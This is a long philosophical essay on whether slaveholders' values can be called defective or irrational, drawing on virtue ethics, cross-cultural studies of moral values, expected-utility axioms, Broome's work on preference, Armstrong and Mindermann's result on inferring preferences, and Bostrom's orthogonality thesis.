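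In an interview with the magazine *Philosophy Now*, she said that someone who torments children for fun has a vice in any age and any culture. She accepted that much else varies, because nomads and city-dwellers need different things. Her account implies that a master who enjoys commanding frightened people has something wrong with his will, even if his desires are coherent.

The human way of life is harder to define. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the females ready to mate again sooner, and no biologist would call those lions defective. Most civilisations have kept slaves. If we based our standards on what people commonly do, owning slaves might meet them.

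Foot has two replies. The first is that fitting in with one's surroundings is not enough. She told Voorhoeve that a predator in a zoo may be better off without its fierceness, although lacking it is still a defect. A man's hardness might likewise help him prosper in a slave society and still be a defect. Her second reply is that human flourishing requires happiness, since a person could survive and have children yet live wretchedly. This seems right, but it loses some of the advantage of starting with owls, whose way of feeding we can learn by watching them. We could not learn in the same way whether a planter's life of command is happy in the sense Foot intends.

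### Nussbaum, Wong and Harris

In "Non-Relative Virtues" (1988), Martha Nussbaum tries to show that when people from very different societies disagree about a virtue, they are at least disagreeing about the same thing. She starts from experiences that every human life includes, such as facing death, having bodily appetites and sharing out limited goods. Everyone has to respond to these somehow, and a virtue is whatever it takes to respond well. "Courage" first means responding well to danger, and people then argue about what that involves. She compares this to "thunder", which people used for a noise in the clouds long before they could explain it, so their rival explanations were about the same noise.

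On this account, a planter and an abolitionist both answer the question of how to divide work, goods and authority among people who all need them, so the planter cannot say that his society simply has another virtue in place of justice. But Nussbaum's argument shows only that their answers compete. To find out which is better, we still have to look at how people live under each.

David Wong, a philosopher at Duke University, argues in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that there is no single true morality and that several may be equally good, but that human nature and the purposes of morality limit which ones are adequate. A morality has to help people cooperate and help each person order their conflicting desires. Within these limits, communities may differ in how they weigh individual rights against duties to the group. Wong also requires that a morality be justifiable to those who live under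 it, without depending on falsehoods.

That requirement would exclude most of the published Southern defences of slavery. Hammond and Stephens relied on false claims about Black people, and neither addressed the people who had to obey. But Wong limits what can count as an adequate morality, which is not quite the same as limiting what a person can value. A master who wants slaves but does not claim that morality permits it has no moral claim to justify.

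The neuroscientist Sam Harris relies on a simpler idea in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). He asks us to imagine every conscious creature suffering as much as it can for as long as it can. He says this situation is bad if anything is, and any change that relieves some of the suffering is an improvement. Harris concludes that moral questions are about the well-being of conscious creatures, and that science can in principle answer them. He pictures the possible ways of living as a landscape with many peaks and valleys, so several very different societies might do equally well. In our earlier example, Harris would count the slaves' losses in full, which puts slavery lower on the landscape than abolition.

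### Whose account of flourishing?

All these views need some account of what makes a life go well. The sociologist Philip Gorski hoped that social science could discover one. In *Whose Flourishing?*, a reply to Gorski, Sabl (2013) doubts that scholars will ever agree on one. He compares Nussbaum's list of human goods with that of John Finnis, a Catholic legal philosopher. Both claim to follow Aristotle. Nussbaum's list includes bodily integrity, emotional attachment, political voice and the protection of other species. Finnis leaves these out and includes religion, which he considers central to human life. Their disagreement depends partly on whether human beings have souls, and Sabl points out that no observation can settle that.

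The classic social theorists disagreed too. The young Karl Marx thought selling one's labour for wages was dehumanising. Émile Durkheim treated suicide as a sign that something was wrong with a society, but Sabl notes that, judged by suicide rates, Greeks in 2011 would have been flourishing five times as much as the French. He expects that the more insight an account of flourishing contains, the fewer people will accept it.

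This matters for arguments about slavery because Hammond and Fitzhugh criticised wage labour. If we condemned slavery only by a rich theory like Marx's, they could reply that the same theory condemned the factories of Massachusetts. But Sabl accepts that a careful observer can quickly tell whether someone is dying, diseased, injured, badly underfed, imprisoned or being tortured, and that these conditions are plainly bad. Such observations are enough to establish most of the harm that slavery did to the enslaved. The economic historian Richard Steckel estimated that about half of enslaved children in the United States died before the age of five, roughly twice the rate for white children. Owners also whipped adults and hunted those who escaped.

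Finnis and Nussbaum would also agree about slavery. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which deprived them of knowledge, one of the goods on Finnis's list. Owners could sell a woman's children, which undermined the goods that Finnis calls sociability and Nussbaum calls attachment. So we can see that slavery was bad for the enslaved without choosing between the two lists.

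That agreement depends on applying the lists to everyone, which Aristotle did not do. He thought that flourishing consisted in using reason well over a whole life, and that free men needed leisure for it. In the *Politics* he says that slaves have no share in happiness or in a life based on choice. Because he believed that some people were slaves by nature, he could conclude that slavery took nothing from them that they could otherwise have had. Modern Aristotelians reject this psychology, and without it his own account of flourishing is a strong argument against slavery. But his example shows that a person can have an elaborate theory of the human good and still exclude the people whose labour his own flourishing depends on.

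### What mastery does to the master

Thomas Jefferson, who owned more than six hundred people during his life, thought slavery was bad for owners. In Query XVIII of *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he wrote that masters were constantly exercising "the most boisterous passions". He described a child watching his father rage at a slave and then treating smaller slaves the same way. Jefferson thought it would take "a prodigy" to grow up this way with his morals intact. He added that slavery made white people idle, since in a warm climate nobody will work for himself if he can make someone else do it.

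Frederick Douglass saw a similar change in an adult. His *Narrative* describes being sent as a boy to live with Hugh and Sophia Auld in Baltimore. Sophia had worked as a weaver and had never controlled a slave. She treated Douglass kindly and began teaching him to read, until her husband told her that this was unlawful and would make the boy unfit to be a slave. She stopped, and later became even fiercer than her husband about preventing Douglass from reading, rushing at him to snatch away a newspaper when she saw him with one. Douglass wrote that slavery "proved as injurious to her as it did to me".

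Douglass was writing to turn readers against slavery, and we have only his account of Sophia Auld. But he had little reason to exaggerate how kind she had been at first, and a change in one woman is better evidence than a comparison between slaveholders and other people, who may already have been different. His story also explains why holding a slave would change someone. Auld could not keep Douglass as a slave and also help him learn, so she had to suppress the kindness that had made her want to help.

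Probably not all owners suffered in this way. William Byrd, who owned a large plantation in Virginia, kept a secret diary in shorthand. In February 1709 he recorded that he had said his prayers, that Jenny and Eugene had been whipped, and that he had done his morning exercises. He then read law and Italian. He ended many entries by thanking God for good health, good thoughts and good humour. The diary does contain scenes like those Jefferson described, including a quarrel with his wife after she had Jenny burned with a hot iron, but the whippings do not seem to have troubled him.

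Byrd comes close to being a contented master. If Jefferson is right, Byrd's character was worse than it would otherwise have been, and we have to ask whether this was bad *for him*. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, an interpretation of Foot's view, argues that a worse character is necessarily bad for the person who has it. What is good for a living thing is whatever furthers or makes up its good, and its good consists in using the capacities that make it a good member of its kind. On this reading, a master with a damaged capacity for sympathy is badly off even if he never notices, just as a man can have a disease without symptoms.

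Foot was less sure. She told *Philosophy Now* that of course one can call a wicked person happy, but that she could not separate happiness from virtue altogether. Her main example was a group of people whom the Nazis were about to execute for refusing to cooperate. In their last letters they wrote about the wives and children they would never see again. Foot imagined one of them saying that happiness was not possible for him if he could live only by betraying his comrades. She thought it would be "goody-goody" to conclude that he lost nothing by refusing, but she said she was "stuck" on how he could lose something if betrayal could not have made him happy.

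The letter-writers help explain why a decent person could not be happy as a slaveholder. If Byrd's daughter had inherited his plantation and found slavery repugnant, she could not have counted the comfort it gave her as part of a happy life. But her father didn't share her revulsion, and the example gives us no reason to think he was missing anything by his own standards.

Foot suggested elsewhere that great happiness must come from something deep in human nature, such as love of one's children and friends, work, freedom or truth. Cahn, in *The Happy Immoralist*, answers with a character called Fred, based on several people he had known. Fred cares only about fame, wealth and a reputation for honesty, and he is a thorough liar. Cahn thinks such a man can be happy. Byrd is a harder case for Foot than Fred is, because Byrd did value several of the things on her list. He loved learning, worked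 hard and had many friends. A slaveholder can therefore have much of what is deep in human life while denying it to the people he enslaves.

Julia Annas, a philosopher who defends an ancient conception of happiness, would deny that Byrd's good humour shows he was happy. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), she distinguishes the circumstances of a life from the living of it. Health, money and education are circumstances, and a person can use them well or badly, as a carpenter can with good wood. Happiness in her sense depends on how well someone lives over a whole life. Byrd had excellent circumstances, but he used them to frighten and hurt people, so on this account he was not living happily, whatever he wrote in his diary.

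Annas is right that most people want more than to feel satisfied. A man who learns that his friends have always despised him does not say his life was fine until he found out. The planters who were shocked when trusted servants left during the Civil War had evidently wanted the servants' affection to be real. But Byrd was not deceived about anything he cared about. If we tell him that treating people unjustly keeps him from being happy, he can reply that he never wanted the kind of happiness that requires justice. Annas could still be right about what happiness is, but her argument would not worry him much.

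### Why the slaves' flourishing should matter to him

Suppose mastery does harm the master. The partial master, who gives his slaves' welfare a weight of 0.2, values slavery at 4. He would free his slaves if he discovered that owning them damaged his character and he counted that damage as a loss of 5. But the enslaved lose 30 whether or not his character suffers, and another owner with a tougher character might lose only 1 and keep his slaves. It would be strange if the case against slavery depended on how well owners withstood it. We need to know whether the slaves' loss of 30 is itself a reason for a master to free them.

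Foot thought that flourishing does set limits on values. In the *Philosophy Now* interview, she considers a man who says he is too selfish to care what happens to the next generation. She compares him to a young smoker who isn't frightened by the thought of getting cancer in forty years. The smoker has a reason to stop even though he does not care now, so reasons do not depend on caring. She had argued the opposite in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), which she calls "so wrong" in the interview. If the selfish man admits that he has a reason to act but asks why he *should*, she thinks he no longer understands the word. He can still say "I'm bloody well not going to," but he would be refusing without giving an argument.

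Foot's example of the smoker is not enough to show that a master has reason to care about his slaves, because the smoker's cancer will be his own. Sobel's principle about later desires could explain the smoker's reason to quit without implying that he has any reason to care about strangers. Foot therefore has to rely on her claim that acting for good reasons is part of being a non-defective human being, and that human beings who reason well treat other people's needs as reasons. Someone who doubts that a ruthless master is defective will also doubt this claim.

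Foot's best point is that the master, too, has assumptions to defend. He says that he has reason only to get what he wants, and she asks how he knows. His claim is usually treated as the cautious view, which leaves the moralist to prove anything further. But prudence already requires a person to act against some present desires, and Foot asks why we should accept prudence as rational and reject justice. The master has no obvious answer. He may not need one to carry on, but he cannot claim that reason is on his side merely because he does not care.

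Harris has more trouble here. A master can agree that universal misery would be terrible, since it would include his own. It does not follow that he should want the highest total well-being, because he may prefer a place on the landscape where he does well and others suffer. According to *Rational Man*, utilitarians have always struggled to show why anyone has to think about other people. Harris answers his critics by comparing morality to medicine, where nobody thinks doctors must refute a man who does not care about being healthy. That is a fair reply to someone who denies there are facts about well-being. But the master accepts those facts, and he is more like a man who wants medicine only for his own family.

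### What sixty societies approve of

This gap would matter less if every society already taught its members to care about other people's interests. Some evidence suggests that every society does. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property.

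They chose a sample of 60 societies, designed to represent all parts of the world, from an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of how particular peoples live. They gathered 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, read the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The team ended up with 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief did not fear the victim.

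*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies. The researchers listed words for each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and used a computer to count them in 9,653 paragraphs. The figures below are the percentages of societies in which each method found evidence of the value.

| Behaviour | Human readers, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, 196 others |
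|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (the word count adds generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Dividing disputed goods | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Respecting property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

A low figure does not mean that people disapproved, because often the anthropologists had not written about the subject. Curry and colleagues found more of the values in societies for which they had more paragraphs. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a paper about research on religion, warns that such gaps can bias studies based on archives of this kind.

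The first study is the stronger of the two, though its readers often disagreed before they discussed their answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.58 overall and only 0.14 for dividing disputed goods, because the third reader had included ordinary sharing. They disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all, and no reader called a behaviour good where another called it bad. A bigger worry is that the instructions let readers count a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. Words like "brave" and "fair" are also normally compliments, so researchers who look for bravery and fairness are likely to find people praising them.

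The word count is much less reliable. Human readers had found family values in 138 of the paragraphs from the original 60 societies. The computer flagged 110 of these but also 469 others, so only about one in five of its matches was correct. It also cannot distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". Alfano and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that the errors are probably similar in all the societies, so that the values are about as common in the new ones as in the old. That is plausible, but the second study adds less independent support than its size suggests.

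Other researchers questioned the theory in comments published with the first study. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also moralise about sex, the treatment of the dead and hitting someone. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who had done more thought it fairer to divide the money by effort, while the other preferred equal shares. Both approved of fairness, but each favoured the version that paid them more. A planter and a field hand could likewise both value fairness and still disagree about what is fair.

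Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* quotes Curry as saying that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". This goes beyond the evidence, since the study did not measure how strongly people held each value or what they did when two values conflicted. In his comment, Wong doubted that every such conflict has a single correct resolution. But the results are an objection to the idea that societies value things at random, because the ethnographies of these 60 societies revealed none where people generally thought it wrong to help their families or return a favour.

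### How people who value cooperation can keep slaves

A society can hold all seven values and keep slaves, because the values mostly concern how people should treat those they already count as their own. In Curry and colleagues' instructions to readers, helping one's group includes giving its members preferential treatment and going to war for them, and the rule against theft applies to stealing "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues quote an account of the Bedouin in which stealing an enemy's cattle is "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of".

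A man might bravely raid a neighbouring people and bring back captives to help his group. He might give one captive to his brother, another to his chief and a third to a friend who once lent him a canoe, and he would never take a captive from another man's house. His neighbours could praise him under nearly every heading in the study. Curry and colleagues predict that people will regard some of the harm done in conflicts between groups as morally neutral, on the principle that "all's fair in love and war".

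Some of the values can make slavery more secure. Curry and colleagues mention that societies differed in what people could own, and that in some they could own each other. In those societies, a person who respects property will return a runaway. Deference supports masters directly. Judge Harris appealed to reciprocity when he complained that the North had broken its promises about fugitive slaves. He was accusing Northerners, with some justification, of failing to cooperate with white Southerners.

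The sample also includes societies that kept slaves, such as the Tlingit of the northwest coast of North America and the Akan of West Africa. Readers found approval of five of the seven behaviours among the Tlingit and six among the Akan. Curry and colleagues did not ask whether these peoples thought they owed their slaves anything. Patterson's definition of slavery suggests why they might have thought they owed them little, since a rule to help one's family and group does nothing for people who have no recognised family or group.

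## What a utility function assumes about values

Decision theorists do not usually ask whether there is something wrong with what a master values. They check only whether a person's preferences are consistent with each other. If they are, a utility function can represent them, whatever the preferences are for. It does not follow that a rational person may value anything at all, and the philosopher John Broome has argued that the mathematics itself requires limits on what people can reasonably prefer.

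### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences a utility function can represent when outcomes are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four conditions, or axioms. A ⪯ B means a person likes B at least as much as A, and A ~ B means they like the two equally. The options can be outcomes or lotteries. The lottery {pA, (1 − p)C} gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

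1. *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A. The person can compare any two options.
2. *Transitivity*: if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C. Their preferences do not go round in a circle.
3. *Continuity*: if A ⪯ B ⪯ C, there is some p for which {pA, (1 − p)C} ~ B. Some gamble between the worst option and the best is exactly as attractive as the one in the middle.
4. *Independence*: if A ⪯ B, then {pA, (1 − p)C} ⪯ {pB, (1 − p)C} for any C and any p. Adding the same chance of a third option to both sides does not reverse a preference.

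If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give each outcome a number so that they always prefer the lottery with the higher *expected utility*. To find a lottery's expected utility, we multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add up the results. Conversely, anyone whose preferences we can represent this way satisfies the axioms.

The planter described earlier ranked a harvest brought in by slaves above the same harvest brought in by hired hands, and both above ruin. The numbers 10, 8 and 0 represented this ranking, but 10, 1 and 0 would represent it equally well. To determine the middle number, we can offer him a choice between the harvest with hired hands for certain and a gamble between the other two outcomes. Suppose he is indifferent when the gamble gives him an 80 percent chance of the slave harvest and a 20 percent chance of ruin. The gamble's expected utility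 is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the harvest with hired hands must also have a utility of 8.

We can still choose the zero point and the size of the unit, as we can with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we double the planter's numbers and add 5, we get 25, 21 and 5, and the gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 = 21, which still equals the utility of hired hands. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Ruin's score of 0 is therefore only a result of the scale we chose. The step from hired hands to slaves is a quarter as big as the step from ruin to hired hands on both scales, so that ratio does describe the planter's preferences.

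Each person's scale has its own zero and unit, so we can't use the theorem to compare one person's numbers with another's. When we supposed that masters gain 10 from slavery and the enslaved lose 30, we assumed a common measure of welfare. Anyone who wants to condemn slavery by adding up utilities must first justify that measure on other grounds.

The axioms don't restrict which outcomes a person prefers. An abolitionist might assign 10 to the harvest with hired hands, 7 to ruin and 0 to the slave harvest, because she would rather lose her farm than own anyone. Her preferences satisfy the axioms just as well as the planter's do. Judge Harris's preferences could satisfy them too, since he only has to give white extinction a higher number than racial equality.

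The axioms do exclude some people, but not for having bad values. Imagine a stricter abolitionist who would not accept any risk of another person's enslavement, however small, for ten dollars. Continuity requires that at some tiny probability she be indifferent between taking the ten dollars with the risk and leaving things as they are. She denies that there is one, so no utility function of this kind represents her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent. Defenders of continuity point out that people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Similarly, the strict abolitionist may buy cloth without checking whether slaves picked the cotton. But if she really does live by her principle, she violates continuity, while a planter can easily satisfy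 it if he would sell any of his slaves at the right price.

### What the theorem leaves open

The argument "All bishops are made of glass; Gregory of Nyssa was a bishop; so Gregory was made of glass" is valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises. But its validity doesn't show that a bishop could be made of glass, or that it would be reasonable to think so. Likewise, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't show that a person could value anything whatsoever, or could reasonably do so.

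If we assign any numbers we like to a list of outcomes and rank lotteries by their expected value, the ranking will satisfy the axioms. We could give 1 to having a saucer of mud and 0 to everything else. This doesn't show that anyone could have those preferences, so it doesn't refute Anscombe, who doubted that anyone could want a saucer of mud without seeing some good in it. Even if someone could, we would still have to ask whether the preference was reasonable. Decision theorists deliberately set that question aside because they are looking for the least that rationality requires. Foot can therefore accept the theorem and still hold that a man who loves mastery has a defect in his will.

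A utility function may not show what a person values for its own sake. In his 1954 version of the theory, the statistician Leonard Savage separated beliefs from desires by assigning probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes. His outcomes have to include everything that matters to the person. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later let any state of affairs have a desirability, which is the average desirability of the different ways it might come about.

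Suppose the mistaken master, who cares equally about everyone, is 90 percent sure that his slaves gain 5 from slavery and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they lose 30. He values slavery at 15 in the first case and −20 in the second, so its desirability for him is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × (−20) = 11.5. The dominating master, who knows the facts, values it at 12. Both men value abolition at 0 and machines at 10, so their numbers are on the same scale. They value slavery almost equally, but the mistaken master does so because of a false belief and the dominating master because he loves command.

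### Maurice's holiday

Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that the axioms would forbid nothing if there were no limits on what people can reasonably prefer. He was arguing against the *moderate Humean*, who thinks that reason requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another but never condemns a single preference by itself. Mamou reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018).

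Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. The usual objection to circular preferences is that they would cost him money. If Maurice has booked a trip to the mountains, he should be willing to pay a dollar to go to Rome instead, another dollar to stay at home, and a third to go to the mountains. He would then have his original booking and three dollars less.

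Maurice denies that he is going in a circle. He thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but sees nothing cowardly in staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. For him these are different outcomes, so he has four to rank:

1. staying at home after turning down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home after turning down the mountains

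This ranking is transitive, and it explains all three of his choices.

Sometimes this kind of redescription is plainly right. Amartya Sen imagined a guest who chooses a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and a small apple over a big one. The guest is being polite, since the host will get whatever is left. Taking the big apple and leaving the host a small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving an orange.

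Economists have used the same method to defend people who seem to violate independence. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. These preferences conflict with independence, but the conflict disappears if getting nothing after giving up a certain $2,400 counts as a worse outcome than getting nothing when no certain prize was available, because it comes with regret.

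But anyone can do this with any set of choices. Suppose Maurice had no views about cowardice and simply chose in a circle. We could still describe each outcome by what he would turn down to get it. He would then have chosen Rome-instead-of-mountains over mountains-instead-of-Rome, home-instead-of-Rome over Rome-instead-of-home, and mountains-instead-of-home over home-instead-of-mountains. Each of these six outcomes appears in only one choice, so his choices, described this way, cannot form a circle.

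Transitivity would still apply to how he ranked, say, staying at home after turning down Rome against staying at home after turning down the mountains, but nobody could offer him that choice. Broome calls the preferences a person could act on *practical*, and concludes that transitivity would not restrict these preferences at all.

He considers two solutions. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people draw whatever distinctions they like but require them to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference gives them no reason for a preference. Under either solution, Maurice's defence succeeds if cowardice is worth avoiding, but his preferences are circular if the difference between his two ways of staying at home gives him no reason to prefer one.

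Both solutions treat some preferences as irrational in themselves, which no Humean can accept. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must either give up Humeanism or become an extreme Humean, who allows any pattern of choice.

Calhoun dreaded slavery for himself and praised it for others. He can escape the charge of inconsistency by treating a white man's enslavement and a Black man's enslavement as different outcomes. On Broome's view, we may ask whether the difference in colour is a reason to prefer one to the other. If it is not, Calhoun has to be indifferent between them, so he cannot welcome one and dread the other. But Broome has shown at most that *some* distinctions cannot be reasons for a preference. A planter could agree that the day of the week never matters and insist that colour does. We would still need an argument that he is wrong about colour, and transitivity does not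 provide one.

### What Maurice cares about

The philosopher James Dreier defended the Humean in *Rational preference* (1996). He would ask Maurice whether he actually cares that staying at home means turning down the mountains. If Maurice does care, his preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed that they form a circle, or had noticed but had no such concern, they are irrational. Transitivity therefore rules out some preferences without anyone having to tell Maurice what he ought to care about.

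Dreier tests this by asking Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home after being offered Rome. Maurice could never face this choice, but he can imagine it. If he prefers staying at home in that case, turning down the mountains must be what makes staying at home worse for him.

Mamou answers with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but she feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails Dreier's test, because she prefers skiing to staying at home whatever else she was offered. Dreier could reply that the test for her should be about Rome instead. But then we need to know what someone cares about before choosing the right test, or else ask them about a great many impossible choices.

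Mamou's own defence of the Humean is that decision theory applies only after someone has described the problem, and that the description should include everything the person cares about. If Maurice says that only the destination matters, there are three outcomes and his preferences are inconsistent. If he says that cowardice matters too, there are four and his preferences are consistent. He cannot say both, and decision theorists should not tell him which to say. Mamou admits that someone might still argue for limits on preferences when we decide how to describe the problem.

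This seems to answer Broome's claim that the moderate Humean must become an extreme one. The answer works only if there is a fact about what Maurice cares about beyond his choices, since we can always invent distinctions that make his choices consistent. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, is to prefer the description that best balances simplicity against fit with the rest of a person's preferences. If Maurice also accepts dares and hates to leave an argument early, it is simpler to suppose that he fears looking like a coward than to assume he has a separate taste for each occasion.

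### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour is not enough on its own. The paper divides a person into two parts. A *reward function* represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts.

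"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because we can always suppose that the person's planner ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour we saw. The paper also assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help.

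The partial and mistaken masters show how the problem can arise without such a strange planner. The partial master, who gives the enslaved a weight of 0.2, values slavery at 4. The mistaken master originally thought the enslaved gained from slavery. Suppose instead that he gives everyone equal weight but thinks the enslaved exaggerate, so he divides every report of their suffering by five. He believes they lose 6, so he also values slavery at 10 − 6 = 4.

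Both men keep their slaves, and both would buy machines instead if they could. If slavery were crueller and the enslaved lost 60, both men would value it at −2 and give it up. They make the same choices at every level of suffering, because only a fifth of it counts in either man's decision. Their choices about slavery therefore can't show which man cares too little about the suffering and which underestimates it.

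The test we used earlier, which offers machines to pick out the dominating master, has the same weakness. The original mistaken master values slavery at 15 and machines at 10. If he never listens to correction, he will keep his slaves when the machines arrive, just as the dominating master does.

Choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to reject even the silliest ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any correct explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a program that just lists the behaviour. Some absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that program. The table shows three of them for the partial master's behaviour, alongside the two sensible explanations.

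| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Partial master | Everyone's welfare, with the enslaved at a weight of 0.2 | Knows the facts and picks the best option |
| Mistaken master | Everyone's welfare equally | Divides the slaves' losses by five, then picks what looks best |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Would do the same whatever he wanted |
| Always successful | To do exactly what he does | Picks the best option |
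| Always wrong | Everyone's misery, the masters' above all | Picks the worst option every time |

The man in the last row has the partial master's reward function with the sign of every number reversed, and a planner that reverses the signs back. His program is the partial master's with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple. An observer who relied on simplicity could not even tell whether the planter wanted people to be well off or miserable.

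Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would find sensible is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include the details of human error. For example, someone describing people's bias towards numbers they have just seen would have to explain why it seems to affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is a conjecture, and their results about simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language, though nobody has defined exactly what counts as reasonable. But even without the conjecture, simplicity gives us no reason to prefer the sensible explanation to its reverse.

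We might be better able to work out what a person wants if we could see how they reach a decision. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence that he will beat her. The two aims are opposites in this situation, but either could lead her to call. If we could read her decision procedure, we could check whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob.

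Historians can infer a planter's beliefs by comparing his decisions. We concluded that John Townsend did not really believe that slaves were content, because he also expected them to run away if they could. That conclusion assumes that he used the same beliefs about his slaves when he defended slavery as when he worried about losing them. If he kept the two subjects separate in his mind, he could have sincerely believed both that slaves were content and that they would run away if they could.

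Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative assumptions*. They think people must share many of them, since we often agree about what other people want and where they go wrong. One is the principle of charity, which Davidson and Lewis used to interpret speakers. Another is *revealed preference*, the economists' idea that people want whatever they choose, which would make the mistaken master impossible by definition.

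Researchers have since tried to let a machine learn people's errors instead of assuming them. Rohin Shah and colleagues reported mixed results in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Their program learned how simulated agents planned, and it sometimes inferred the agents' goals better than a program that assumed the wrong bias. But the approximations it needed reduced accuracy more than the learning improved it. The program also relied on assumptions, such as that the agents were close to rational or that the researchers already knew the agents' goals in some tasks.

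Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because whether a planter discounted his slaves' pain or did not believe they felt it is a question of fact about him, even if we cannot answer it from his behaviour. The assumption that people usually notice suffering in front of them is also a factual claim, and it could be false of a particular planter. So needing such assumptions to find out what people value does not show that nobody could have values that break them.

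## Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

A utility function can rank slavery above everything else, but whether an intelligent mind could have such a ranking is a separate question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that it could. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any *final goal*, his term for a fundamental value. He imagines machines that want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. A machine that wanted only to own people would be another example.

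Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He says Parfit's Tuesday man may be irrational but could still be an excellent planner. So Bostrom is claiming less than Hume, who said that no end is contrary to reason. Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis, because if beliefs never move anyone by themselves, a mind could learn everything and keep its old goals. But Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right, because even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an intelligent mind might never form them or might have another desire strong enough to override them.

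A year later, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong pointed out that the thesis is false if taken literally. A mind that wants above all to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a mind whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. Armstrong set such goals aside and argued that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal. He began with scientists, who have ranged from the humane Charles Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's germ-warfare programme and experimented on prisoners. These examples show that intelligence does not make people kind, but they are all human, so they provide little evidence about minds unlike ours.

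### Possible, easy to build, likely

One could claim that a mind with a cruel or pointless goal is possible, that it would be as easy to build as any other mind, or that someone is likely to build it. Bostrom's thesis is only the first of these claims. He says in a note that giving a superintelligent machine the goal we chose might still be hard, even if we knew how to make it intelligent.

Armstrong uses AIXI to show that such minds are possible. AIXI is a mathematical design for an agent that would earn whatever reward we specify about as well as any agent could. No real computer could run it. But suppose an agent with that much ability had some goal and tried to design a real machine with the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that the agent would fail, and that a human society would fail too, even with a million years, vast resources and a strong desire to succeed.

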